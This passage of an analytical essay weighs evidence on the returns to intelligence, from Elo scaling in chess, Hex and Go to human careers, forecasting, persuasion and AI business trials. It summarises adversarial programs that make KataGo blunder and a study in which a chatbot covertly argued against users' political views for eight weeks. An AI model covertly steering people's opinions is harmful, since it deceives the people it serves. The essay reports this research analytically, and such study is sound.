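Only the differences between ratings matter, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating wouldn't change any predictions. The formula also assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A usually beats C. Jones (2021) points out in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* that this isn't always true, and that the ratings would be useless for rock-paper-scissors.

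### What a doubling of computing time is worth

The free chess program Stockfish has won twelve seasons in a row of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a competition between programs. *Useful data*, a collection of the Stockfish project's own measurements, includes matches between Stockfish 17 and Stockfish 14. In some matches both versions had equal time, and in others Stockfish 14 had four, six or eight times as much. Comparing the equal-time matches with the eightfold ones shows how much the extra time helped Stockfish 14. Some matches began from roughly balanced openings and others from openings that favour one side.

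| Openings | Basic time per game | Elo gain from eight times as much | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 10 seconds | 183 | 61 |
| One-sided | 60 seconds | 118 | 39 |
| Balanced | 10 seconds | 123 | 41 |
| Balanced | 60 seconds | 64 | 21 |

Extra time added much less playing strength in the longer games. *Multi-Threading at Root* (2025), a forum discussion, gives a rule of thumb that doubling speed typically adds 50 to 80 points, probably towards the low end. This estimate fits the faster games better than the slower ones.

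Stronger versions also gain less from extra time. In very fast games from one-sided openings, Stockfish 7 gained 38 points from 20% more time, while Stockfish 15 gained about 25.

People noticed this decline long ago and tried to extrapolate it to a ceiling. In *Elo points gain from doubling time*, Kai Laskos estimated that one doubling adds 107 · t^(−0.20) Elo points, where t is the thinking time per move in seconds. A doubling adds 107 points at one second per move and about 38 at three minutes. Each doubling adds 87% as much as the one before, so unlimited time would add only about 820 points beyond one second per move. Laskos put the limit for Komodo 5, a leading program of the time, at a rating of around 4,000. But this limit is for one program given more time, and a better program could have a higher one.

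Stockfish 17's lead over Stockfish 14 barely changed when both programs had more time. In games from one-sided openings with equal time, it led by 165 points at 10 seconds and 164 at 60 seconds. To catch up, Stockfish 14 needed about 6 times as much time in the 10-second games and about 16 times as much in the 60-second games. A better method can therefore still bring large gains even as additional computing time brings smaller ones.

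### Draws and one-sided openings

Much of the decline comes from draws. According to the Stockfish project's FAQ, top programs of similar strength draw almost 100% of their games from the starting position or any balanced opening, especially when they have plenty of time. A program has little room to raise its score when it already rarely loses and can hardly ever win.

Organisers of computer chess tournaments try to reduce draws by using openings that give one side a clear advantage. The programs play each opening twice and swap sides, so neither benefits overall. If the advantage is well chosen, the stronger program may win from the favoured side and draw from the other. If it is too large, both programs win from the favoured side and the pair is tied. The African Chess Confederation calls these openings "busted", and reports that the final of TCEC's Season 23 began with one.

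The figures below, from Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*, give Stockfish's results in four of the 100-game finals it has won.

| Season | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (2018–19) | Leela Chess Zero | 10 | 81 | 9 |
| 20 (2020–21) | Leela Chess Zero | 14 | 78 | 8 |
| 25 (2023) | Leela Chess Zero | 27 | 50 | 23 |
| 29 (2026) | Reckless | 41 | 36 | 23 |

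Draws fell by more than half while the programs were getting stronger, so the draw rate in these finals reflects the openings more than how close the programs are to perfect play.

The choice of openings also changes the apparent size of an improvement. In the 60-second games at equal time, Stockfish 17 led Stockfish 14 by 164 Elo points from one-sided openings but by 72 from balanced ones. The gap from balanced openings was small mainly because 22,234 pairs of games were tied. Of the remaining pairs, Stockfish 17 won 13,475 and lost 131.

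The Stockfish project also uses a measure that ignores tied pairs and compares the pairs won with the pairs lost. Between the 10-second and 60-second games from one-sided openings, the gain from eight times as much computing time fell by 15% on this measure, compared with 36% in Elo. From balanced openings, it fell by 19% instead of 48%. Adam Hair reported in the forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?* that the decline for another program, Gaviota, was also much smaller without draws. Extra computing time therefore loses some value at high levels, but much of the decline in Elo comes from how the scale treats draws.

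Chess engines have continued to improve. The Stockfish project reports that Stockfish 19 gains up to 44 Elo points over Stockfish 18 and wins more than three times as many game pairs as it loses. A 44-point gap corresponds to an expected score of 56% for the stronger engine.

### Larger boards and the cost of perfect play

Nobody knows how to play chess perfectly, so chess ratings can't show how far a program is from perfect play. Jones used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect their own two sides of the board. The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9, and Jones set its rating to zero.

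He trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The networks learned only by playing against themselves, using the AlphaZero method, which combines a network with a search through possible moves. He saved copies during training and had them play 700 million games against each other. For each board size, he then plotted the best rating that any network achieved with a given amount of training computation.

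The curve had the same shape on every board. It was flat at first, while the networks played no better than chance, then climbed steadily and flattened again at perfect play. Individual networks often levelled off earlier. A small network might stop improving well short of perfect play while a larger one kept climbing, so the small network's plateau was not the game's ceiling.

On the slope, ten times as much computation added about 500 points, so a doubling added about 150, enough to win roughly two games in three. Jones noticed that a simple model gives almost the same result. In the model, each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins exactly two thirds of the time.

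Each extra row and column multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about 7, so a 9 × 9 board needed roughly 118,000 times as much as a 3 × 3 board. Perfect play on 9 × 9 took just under three hours on one graphics card. If the same trend continued, an 11 × 11 board would take about six days, and a 19 × 19 board nearly 100,000 years. Enough computation for perfect play on a small board may therefore leave a player far below the ceiling on a larger board with the same rules.

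A player can also make up for less training by searching more during the game. On the 9 × 9 board, a network with ten times as much training needed about 15 times less search to reach the same rating.

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), Neumann and Gros found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago. They also found that the best network size grows with the computation available, so adding computation without enlarging the network would make the returns fall off too early. All these games have exact rules and allow unlimited practice, and Jones wondered whether the smoothness of his curves was peculiar to Hex.

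### Felten's analogy with machine design

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, used chess to question whether machines that design better machines would cause an explosion of intelligence. In a post for the Princeton CITP blog, he pointed out that the ratings of chess programs had risen in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, although computing power and the quality of algorithms had both grown exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, exponential growth in a machine's intelligence brings only linear growth in its performance as a designer. Writing I for intelligence and T for time, he assumed

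dI/dT ∝ log I

which makes intelligence grow roughly as T log T, barely faster than a straight line. Felten said we can't know whether machine design works this way, but he found it very plausible.

The argument depends on Elo being the right measure of output. Elo is a logarithmic scale on which each 400-point difference between two players multiplies the ratio of their expected scores by ten. We can define a player's strength, γ, so that two players' expected scores are proportional to their strengths. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that when ratings rise with the logarithm of computation, γ rises as a power of computation. At 50 points per doubling of computation, roughly Stockfish's rate, the exponent is 0.42. In Hex, at 500 points per tenfold increase, it is 1.25.

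If a machine's output as a designer behaved like γ instead of like Elo, Felten's model would give very different forecasts.

| Assumed rate of improvement | Resulting growth of intelligence |
|---|---|
| log I (Felten) | About T log T |
| I^0.42 (γ in chess) | About T^1.7 |
| I (for comparison) | Exponential |
| I^1.25 (γ in Hex) | Infinite after a finite time |

The last forecast would fail at some point, since nothing can really become infinite. But the same kind of evidence from games supports anything from slow growth to an explosion, depending on the scale. γ is the natural choice for predicting who wins a contest because it gives the odds. Neither scale is obviously right for predicting how fast machines improve, which would require measuring how many improvements a more capable designer finds in a year.

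Another difference is that part of the flattening in chess comes from draws, which have no equivalent in machine design. Felten's example still shows that exponential growth in inputs need not produce exponential growth in every output we care about, which is enough to challenge anyone who treats an intelligence explosion as certain.

### Playing without a rook

According to the Stockfish FAQ, the gap between Stockfish and people is almost impossible to measure, because a person would have to win or draw at least a handful of games. Handicaps, or *odds*, make a measurement possible. If a program starts without a knight or a rook, the rating at which a person breaks even against it shows roughly how large an advantage in skill makes up for the missing piece.

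The best recent data come from versions of Leela Chess Zero adapted for odds games, which the grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs on his home computers. The table combines results from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). The last column gives the program's *performance rating*, the rating of an opponent who would be expected to score 50% against it.

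| Leela gives up | Person's time | Opponents | Break-even rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds per move | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 2909 |
| Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds per move | Players rated 1900 to 2463 | 2321 |
| Queen, in return for a knight | 3 minutes + 1 second per move | Mostly grandmasters and international masters | 2582 (blitz) |
| Two knights | 90 minutes + 30 seconds per move | Mostly juniors (five games) | 1743 |

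With a rook missing, Leela won 39 of its fast games against the top-50 grandmasters, drew 11 and lost 9. In the long games in Jerusalem, it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Many of the players there were young and probably better than their ratings, so Kaufman estimates that a player would need a rating of about 2400, the level of an international master, to break even with Leela in long games at rook odds. At knight odds, he estimates 2600, the level of a strong grandmaster. According to the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin was leading a long match at knight odds by 4–3 with one game left in January 2025.

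In the queen-for-knight challenge, the chess engine Leela played without its queen and its human opponent played without a knight. The challenge offered $300 to the first strong titled player who finished 30 consecutive games with a positive score. Leela scored over 86% in 300 games against the international masters and the grandmaster who tried, mostly with three minutes per player and no added time. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best players of fast chess, eventually beat Leela 20–14. The next best human result was a 25–32 loss.

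Extra thinking time can therefore also substitute for skill. Kaufman estimates that a strong player's results at rook odds are about 600 points better in a long game than in a three-minute one. (Leela also moved quickly in the long games, and played up to 12 of them at once.) Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, thought rook odds appropriate for Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's top players, with three minutes plus two seconds per move, and knight odds about fair with ten minutes plus five seconds per move.

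An extra rook wins easily with perfect play, so Leela can recover only because people make mistakes. It encourages those mistakes by keeping the position complicated. A contributor to the discussion *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) observed that the program looks for the trickiest move instead of the strongest and avoids trading pieces. In Jerusalem, no player beat Leela at rook odds with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by Lichess, which hosted the games, and some lost with 90–92%. The material Leela can give up therefore depends as much on its opponent's weaknesses as on its own strength. It would usually lose if it started a rook down against a program that rarely errs.

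### Two stones in Go

In Go, the weaker player receives a handicap of extra stones at the start. Lee Sedol lost 4–1 to a program in even games in 2016, and Ke Jie lost 3–0 in 2017. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player in the world, played three games against the program KataGo with a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points of territory. He had five hours per game and KataGo had 20 seconds per move. KataGo also had to stop calculating while he thought, according to the Chinese newspaper Yangcheng Evening News (2026), in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*

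Shin lost the first game, won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that the stones and the extra time were meant to make the chances roughly equal. Three games are too few to check this, since a player with a 30% chance in each game would win at least two of three 22% of the time. Other professionals may need more help. Before a different event in April 2026, a Go player posting as xela in the forum thread *Code Name: BlueSpot* predicted a handicap of three or four stones, based on KataGo's games against a professional in 2024.

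A player who starts with more resources can sometimes simplify the rest of the game, which leaves a more intelligent opponent fewer chances to use its skill. In the second game of his winning match against KataGo, Shin chose a long, well-known opening sequence that settled a large part of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. The Hong Kong Economic Journal (2026) reported in *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* that the third game had no fierce fighting in the middle. The people who beat Leela at rook odds also simplified into winning endgames.

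### Superhuman programs with simple weaknesses

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs specifically to beat KataGo, which was far stronger than any person in even games (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*). The programs did not play Go well, but they won more than 97% of their games by getting KataGo to make serious blunders. The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts could learn it and win consistently without a computer's help.

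A score of 97% corresponds to a lead of about 600 Elo points. Anyone who rated the attacking programs only by these games would conclude that they were far stronger than KataGo, and so even further above the best human players. This is the failure of transitivity that Jones warned about. A program can therefore have a high average rating without being close to perfect play, since no strategy could beat a perfect player 97% of the time in even games.

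The weakness is hard to remove. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences: training on hand-built positions that resemble the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the old one.

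An opponent designed to exploit KataGo needs extensive practice against it before the contest. A rival that keeps changing its methods, or that nobody can practise against, would be harder to exploit. Still, the ceiling on performance against KataGo is much higher than its results against ordinary opponents suggest. Similarly, the poker program Polaris could beat professionals and still lose heavily to an opponent designed to exploit it.

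### Two meanings of saturation

Chess programs have little left to gain in results against each other from balanced openings, which may be what people mean when they say that chess is saturated. The programs still don't always play the best move. Stockfish ignores more than 90% of possible moves to save time, and according to its FAQ, it misses some short checkmates that a slower, exhaustive search would find. But a slightly worse move can still lead to a draw. New versions continue to beat old ones from one-sided openings, where small errors matter more.

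Chess programs play far better than people, partly because the programs are close to the ceiling on playing strength and human champions were well below it. Chess is therefore not saturated in the sense that machines have little advantage over people.

How much a chess program gains against people by getting stronger depends on the starting position. In an even game, a top program already scores almost 100% against anyone, so another 100 Elo points would make no visible difference. If it starts without a rook against someone who breaks even with it at that handicap, the same 100 points would raise its expected score from 50% to 64%.

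## Returns outside games: careers, forecasts, persuasion and business

Outside games, researchers estimate the returns to ability by comparing people with different test scores, or by giving people and AI systems the same task. Comparisons among people cover only the human range of ability. Including AI systems can show whether the best human performance is a ceiling, but only on tasks where someone can score the answers.

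### Swedish test scores by occupation

Barak and Edelman argue that long-range strategy rewards intelligence less than technical work does, citing test scores from the Swedish army. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) had linked these scores to men's later careers. About 90% of Swedish men born between 1951 and 1980 took the tests, usually at 18. A written test measured cognitive ability on a scale from 1 to 9, where 5 is average and each point is half a standard deviation. Psychologists also interviewed men who scored 5 or more and rated their leadership potential on the same scale. The table gives the averages for men in several occupations in 2011.

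| Occupation | Cognitive score | Leadership score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 6.1 | 676 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 6.4 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 | 640 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 | 568 |
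| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 | 530 |
| Academic political scientists | 6.8 | 5.8 | 513 |

Barak and Edelman point out that the jobs with the longest time horizons pay the most, although they seem to demand less cognitive ability. Heads of large companies earn three times as much as doctors but score 0.7 points lower. The earnings figures include women, while the scores are for men only.

Within the long-horizon jobs, however, scores rise with responsibility. The heads of the largest companies score almost a point higher than the heads of the smallest. Politicians show the same pattern. Across six elections from 1991 to 2010, the average cognitive score was 5.6 for unsuccessful council candidates, 6.0 for councillors, 6.4 for mayors and 6.7 for members of parliament. Family background explains only part of politicians' higher scores, because elected politicians outscored their own siblings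 by 70% as much as they outscored the population.

Neither pattern shows the return to ability, because an occupation's average score depends on who enters it, which may have little to do with how much ability improves the work. Jobs that reward several traits will have lower averages on each of them. The cognitive and leadership scores have a correlation of only 0.34, so few men are exceptional at both. Suppose one profession takes the top 1% of men by cognitive score and another takes the top 1% by the sum of the two scores. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the first group averages 2.7 standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability, and the second 2.2. A third profession that takes the top 1% on four unrelated traits, weighing cognitive ability and the other three equally, would average only 1.3. In all three professions, a higher cognitive score improves a man's chances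 of entry.

Top jobs are also scarce. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2015) used the same army tests for more than a million men and found that chief executives were above average in cognitive ability, other psychological traits and height. But according to Science Norway's *The people who become CEOs aren't necessarily the smartest in the company*, a large company often has more than a hundred employees who score higher than its chief executive on the qualities people associate with managers. Only one person can have the job, so most of them would miss out even if the board chose purely on ability. These scores don't measure how much ability helps a chief executive. For that, we would need to compare how companies perform under more and less able chief executives.

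### Whether ability levels off among top earners

Another Swedish result looks more like a ceiling. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared army test scores with wages for 59,000 men. Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year and then stayed flat, at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. The pattern was similar but weaker for occupational prestige. According to Linköping University (2023), differences in prestige among accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to their cognitive ability.

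University of Amsterdam (2023) suggested that luck and social background decide who reaches the very top. It noted that the data covered only the cognitive skills of men in Sweden, so other abilities might still matter for the highest wages.

Even if the plateau is real, it doesn't show that greater ability stops raising earnings. Keuschnigg and colleagues measured the average ability of people at each wage, whereas a return curve gives the average wage of people at each level of ability, and the two can have very different shapes. Suppose 1,000 more able and 1,000 less able people each start a company. The more able succeed 10% of the time and the less able 5% of the time, and luck alone determines the size of a successful founder's fortune. Two thirds of the successful founders are then from the more able group, among millionaires and billionaires alike. Average ability therefore doesn't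 rise with wealth among successful founders, even though the more able people who started companies were twice as likely to become billionaires.

The plateau also did not appear in Finland, which has similar records. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö 2023), a preliminary note, followed men born between 1962 and 1974 and averaged their earnings from age 35 to 45. The Finnish and Swedish curves of test scores against earnings look almost the same below the top tenth of earners. Above that, the Swedish curve flattens and the Finnish one gets steeper. Finnish men in the 90th percentile of earnings scored on average around the 68th percentile of the cognitive test, and those in the top percentile of earnings around the 80th. Among Finland's top 1% of earners, 29% had the highest possible score on the nine-point scale. In Sweden, the share with that score fell steeply among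 the top 3% of earners.

Terviö could not explain the difference. The two countries may separate wages from investment income differently, which matters most for the rich. Swedes took the test before their service and Finns during it, so future high earners in Sweden may have had less reason to try hard. When Terviö instead plotted earnings against ability, earnings rose at every level, and fastest near the top. A plateau that appears in only one of two such similar countries is weak evidence of a general ceiling.

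### Differences within the top 1%

The Nordic tests also have a ceiling. The highest Swedish score, 9, is designed to cover the top 4% of the men tested, so the best of 25 men and the best of 10,000 get the same score. A study using these scores could not detect a benefit of greater ability within that group.

Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, review American studies that avoided this problem by giving 13-year-olds the SAT, a university entrance test for people about 17. Most gifted 17-year-olds would score near the maximum, but the scores of gifted 13-year-olds are well spread out. In one study, researchers followed more than 2,300 children in the top 1% and recorded their achievements over 25 years later. The top quarter of this group were more likely than the bottom quarter to have a doctorate, a scientific or literary publication, a patent or an income in the top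 5%. In one such comparison, 13.2% of the top quarter had earned a patent, compared with 4.8% of the bottom quarter.

Another study followed 320 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 on tests of mathematical or verbal reasoning by age 13. By their late thirties, 44% had doctorates, 15% had patents and 7.5% had tenure at a research university. Lubinski and Benbow conclude that there is no threshold beyond which ability stops mattering. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* adds that people's level of ability predicts how much they achieve, while their balance of mathematical, verbal and spatial ability predicts in which field. Interests and lifestyle preferences also matter, since a brilliant person who doesn't want to work long hours may never compete for the top jobs.

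These results are correlations, and children who score highly at 13 may also get better teaching and more encouragement. Lubinski and Benbow report similar findings when researchers controlled for level of education and university quality, which removes only part of this problem.

Earlier researchers often believed in a threshold above which more ability stops helping, especially for creativity. Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, found little consistent evidence for one. Several of the supporting studies were small, and their estimates of the threshold differed. Among 48,558 people in four long-running American and British cohorts, most outcomes either rose roughly linearly with ability or hardly changed.

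Studies within a profession can make ability seem to stop mattering above a threshold because of *restricted range*. Suppose ability and performance have a correlation of 0.5 across the population, and a profession admits only the top 10% by ability. Among its members, the correlation falls to about 0.23, because they differ much less in ability but just as much in the other things that affect performance. An extra point of ability still improves performance by the same amount, but a manager comparing employees will see little connection between the two.

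The career data therefore show no clear ceiling within the human range but, as Yudkowsky argued against Chollet, they can't show how far the curve continues to rise beyond that range. Careers also reward success relative to other people, so if everyone became more able, there would still be only one chief executive per company.

### Forecasting and irreducible error

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, turned the idea of a low ceiling into a testable prediction. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argued that AI can greatly outperform people on relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. They attributed its dominance in chess mainly to speed, which they thought irrelevant in most areas. On many other tasks, they expected a high *irreducible error*, which no forecaster or planner can avoid because the outcome is partly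 random. They thought people were already close to that limit.

As examples, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams and had simple software. Nor would it be better at persuading people to act against their own interests. They admitted that the prediction needs to be more precise, since it is unclear how much to allow for minor human failings such as limited patience and poor calibration (giving probabilities that are systematically too high or too low).

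Forecasting tournaments often use the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If the best possible estimate from the available information is p and the forecaster says q, then

expected score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is the irreducible error, and the second is the error the forecaster could still remove. If p is 70%, the irreducible error is 0.21. A forecaster who says 60% expects a score of 0.22, and one who knows nothing and says 50% expects 0.25. A perfect forecast therefore beats an ignorant one by only 0.04, so small differences in score can reflect large differences in skill.

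In the formula, p depends on the information available, so what counts as "irreducible" does too. A forecaster with a private poll of the voters has a different p, usually closer to 0 or 1. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is therefore most plausible if AI and people work from the same public information, and less plausible if an AI can collect or read far more.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply published in 2026, argues that the prediction is already becoming outdated. It cites estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute, which compares language models with people on the same questions. The models had passed the median member of the public but remained about 20% behind *superforecasters*, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. That gap was equal to about a year of progress at recent rates, and the institute projected that the models would catch up with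 superforecasters in mid-2027.

These figures show that AI currently trails superforecasters. They don't yet test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't do much better than trained people, which could hold even if AI caught up with them. If superforecasters are near the limit of forecasting accuracy, the models' scores should flatten once they reach the human level; otherwise, they should keep improving. A straight line drawn through past results can't show which will happen.

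The reply's stronger argument comes from protein structure prediction, where accuracy had stalled at around 40% before AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system, reached about 90%. Speed was not the main obstacle. Anyone who had taken the remaining error to be irreducible would have been badly wrong, as in the example of the frequency counter and the repeating coin. But a protein's structure depends on stable physical laws, and AlphaFold had a large database of known structures to learn from, whereas there are fewer past elections to learn from and the voters change between them.

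### Predicting how children's lives turn out

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, which tried to measure irreducible error directly by giving many researchers the same data. A long-running American study had collected nearly 13,000 variables on 4,242 families between a child's birth and the age of nine. The organisers asked 160 teams to predict six outcomes at the age of 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

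Even the best predictions explained only about 20% of the variation in grades and material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. Most teams used complex machine-learning methods, yet the best did only slightly better than a simple regression on four variables. The teams' predictions were also much closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

The return curve here would be nearly flat, at least for the methods of the time. To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They distinguish two kinds of error. Irreducible error comes from events after the data were collected or circumstances nobody recorded, while *learning error* comes from having too few families to find the patterns. With three times as many variables as families, learning error could be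 substantial, and more data would reduce it even if the researchers became no more able.

The result is evidence of a low ceiling for anyone who has only those records and must commit to a prediction six years ahead. A social worker who visits the family every month has more information and can also change the outcome. The same difference between forecasting and steering arose with the pinball table, and it limits how much the challenge implies about planning.

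### Persuasion

Barak and Edelman doubted that intelligence would help much with manipulating people. They wrote that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy has seen its diminishing returns. These examples show that a much more intelligent speaker can fail completely to persuade a listener who doesn't follow arguments, but adults do follow them, and good ones can persuade them.

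In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with the best human persuaders they could find. The AI systems persuaded people more effectively than debate champions did, and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The best human performance was therefore not the ceiling on either task.

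The donations only partly test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. They had criticised earlier tests in which persuaded people lost only a £20 bonus, which went to charity, because people often donate voluntarily. By that standard, raising more money than a canvasser does not show that AI can talk people into harming themselves. *AI is not normal technology* points to several people who harmed themselves or tried to harm others after long conversations with chatbots. Those cases show that a chatbot can contribute to serious harm, but they don't show that it is better at this than a person, because they include no comparison with human influence. So AI has beaten the experts at ordinary persuasion, but the narrower prediction about self-interest remains untested.

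A large advantage in persuasion can also almost disappear when the conditions change. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran an experiment with 3,160 people. Some used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved opinions by 21 points.

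The covert chatbot had weeks to work but could argue only when its user raised the subject, and it had to avoid being obvious. Its low score therefore reflects the few chances it had to act at least as much as any limit on its skill. In Ashby's terms, it had a small set of responses. A more intelligent chatbot might do better under the same restrictions, but it would probably gain more from permission to argue openly. (Even one point may matter in a close election, which is a question about contests rather than about ceilings.)

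### Medical diagnosis on hard and typical cases

Medical diagnosis can test whether AI's advantage shrinks as tasks get easier. In *Building Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI (2026) compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on two sets of simulated cases. The system and the physicians both had to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. One set contained very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, for which the physicians could consult reference materials. The other contained more typical emergency cases.

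| Cases | AI correct | Physicians correct | Difference | Share of physicians' errors the AI's rate would remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 83% | 36% | 47 points | 73% |
| Typical emergency | 80% | 47% | 33 points | 62% |

The AI's advantage over physicians is smaller on typical cases than on hard ones, in both percentage points and the share of errors removed. It is still large, and the physicians got fewer than half of the typical cases right, which left much room for improvement. The AI did slightly worse on typical cases than on hard ones, so they may not have been easier in every respect. On cases that physicians diagnose correctly 98% of the time, no system could lead by more than two percentage points. Competent play in tic-tac-toe also leaves little room for improvement, and the same may be true of much of a doctor's ordinary work.

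Specialists would probably have done better than generalists on the journal's cases, and real patients are harder to question than simulated ones. Even so, the study shows plenty of room to outperform well-trained people in a profession whose members had the highest cognitive scores in the Swedish table. Diagnosis also doesn't depend much on speed, so Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation of why AI beats people at chess doesn't easily fit it. Barak and Edelman's position fits better, because a diagnosis is a product that others can check on its own merits.

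### Long tasks and small businesses

Barak and Edelman expected AI's advantage to fade on long-range plans. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tracks a related quantity called the *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (2026) reported that the horizon on its mostly software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested.

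The 27-hour figure is the length of task that the model completes half the time. If the risk of a fatal mistake were the same in every hour of work, the model would complete tasks of about four hours 90% of the time, and tasks of about 23 minutes 99% of the time. Someone who needs near-certainty could then rely on it only for tasks much shorter than 27 hours.

A time horizon is also different from a planning horizon. A programmer who works for 27 hours gets feedback from failed tests throughout, while the head of a company may wait years to learn whether a strategy was right. METR's results show that AI is not limited to short tasks, but they are little evidence of how well it can carry out plans that no one can check along the way.

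Barak and Edelman imagined two ways for a company to use AI. An AI adviser would propose decisions and explain how each would improve something measurable, such as market share. An AI chief executive would follow a strategy that no one could explain briefly and that, like a queen sacrifice in chess, would pay off only if followed through, which for the company would take years. They saw little evidence that strategies like the chief executive's bring any benefit in the real world.

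Trials of AI in business have mostly involved much more modest decisions. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave language models $500 and a simulated vending machine to stock and price. The best model finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But every model had some runs that went badly wrong and never recovered, for example because it treated an order as delivered when it had not arrived. When Andon Labs, the company behind the test, released a harder version in November 2025, the best model turned $500 into about $5,500 over a simulated year. The company estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000.

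Running a real shop was harder still. *Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month and lost money. Claude sold some items below cost and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. When a customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, Claude said only that it would keep the request in mind.

The models of 2025 fell short in these trials, and much better results were possible with the vending machine. We can't tell from them how much an AI could add at the top of a large company, because a shop gets quick feedback on its prices and faces no rival that responds to its plans.

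### Tasks that are hard to check

Choosing what to work on is closer to strategy than running a shop is. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research, using 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' verdict 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for random guessing. With only 92 pairs, the standard error is about five points, so the model may be no better than guessing, but it probably does fall short of the human figure.

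Newer models did no better. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026), two of them scored close to chance and a third scored below it. Models' scores on this task have stayed flat even though their programming ability has risen sharply. Humans score higher, so this is a plateau rather than a ceiling. The plateau may also depend partly on whose judgement is used, since the test measures agreement with experts, not whether the research they preferred turned out to be more useful.

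In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, a description that fits the contrast between METR's results and TASTE. By then, they expected AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and called the technology transformative, but they still thought people and organisations would determine how fast its effects arrived.

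The gap has at least two possible causes. Open-ended tasks may offer little room for improvement, as Barak and Edelman suspect of long-range strategy. Or models may be harder to train when no one can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one. The TASTE results support the second explanation for research proposals, because people do better than models with the same information. For business strategy, there is no comparable human score to show that higher performance is possible.

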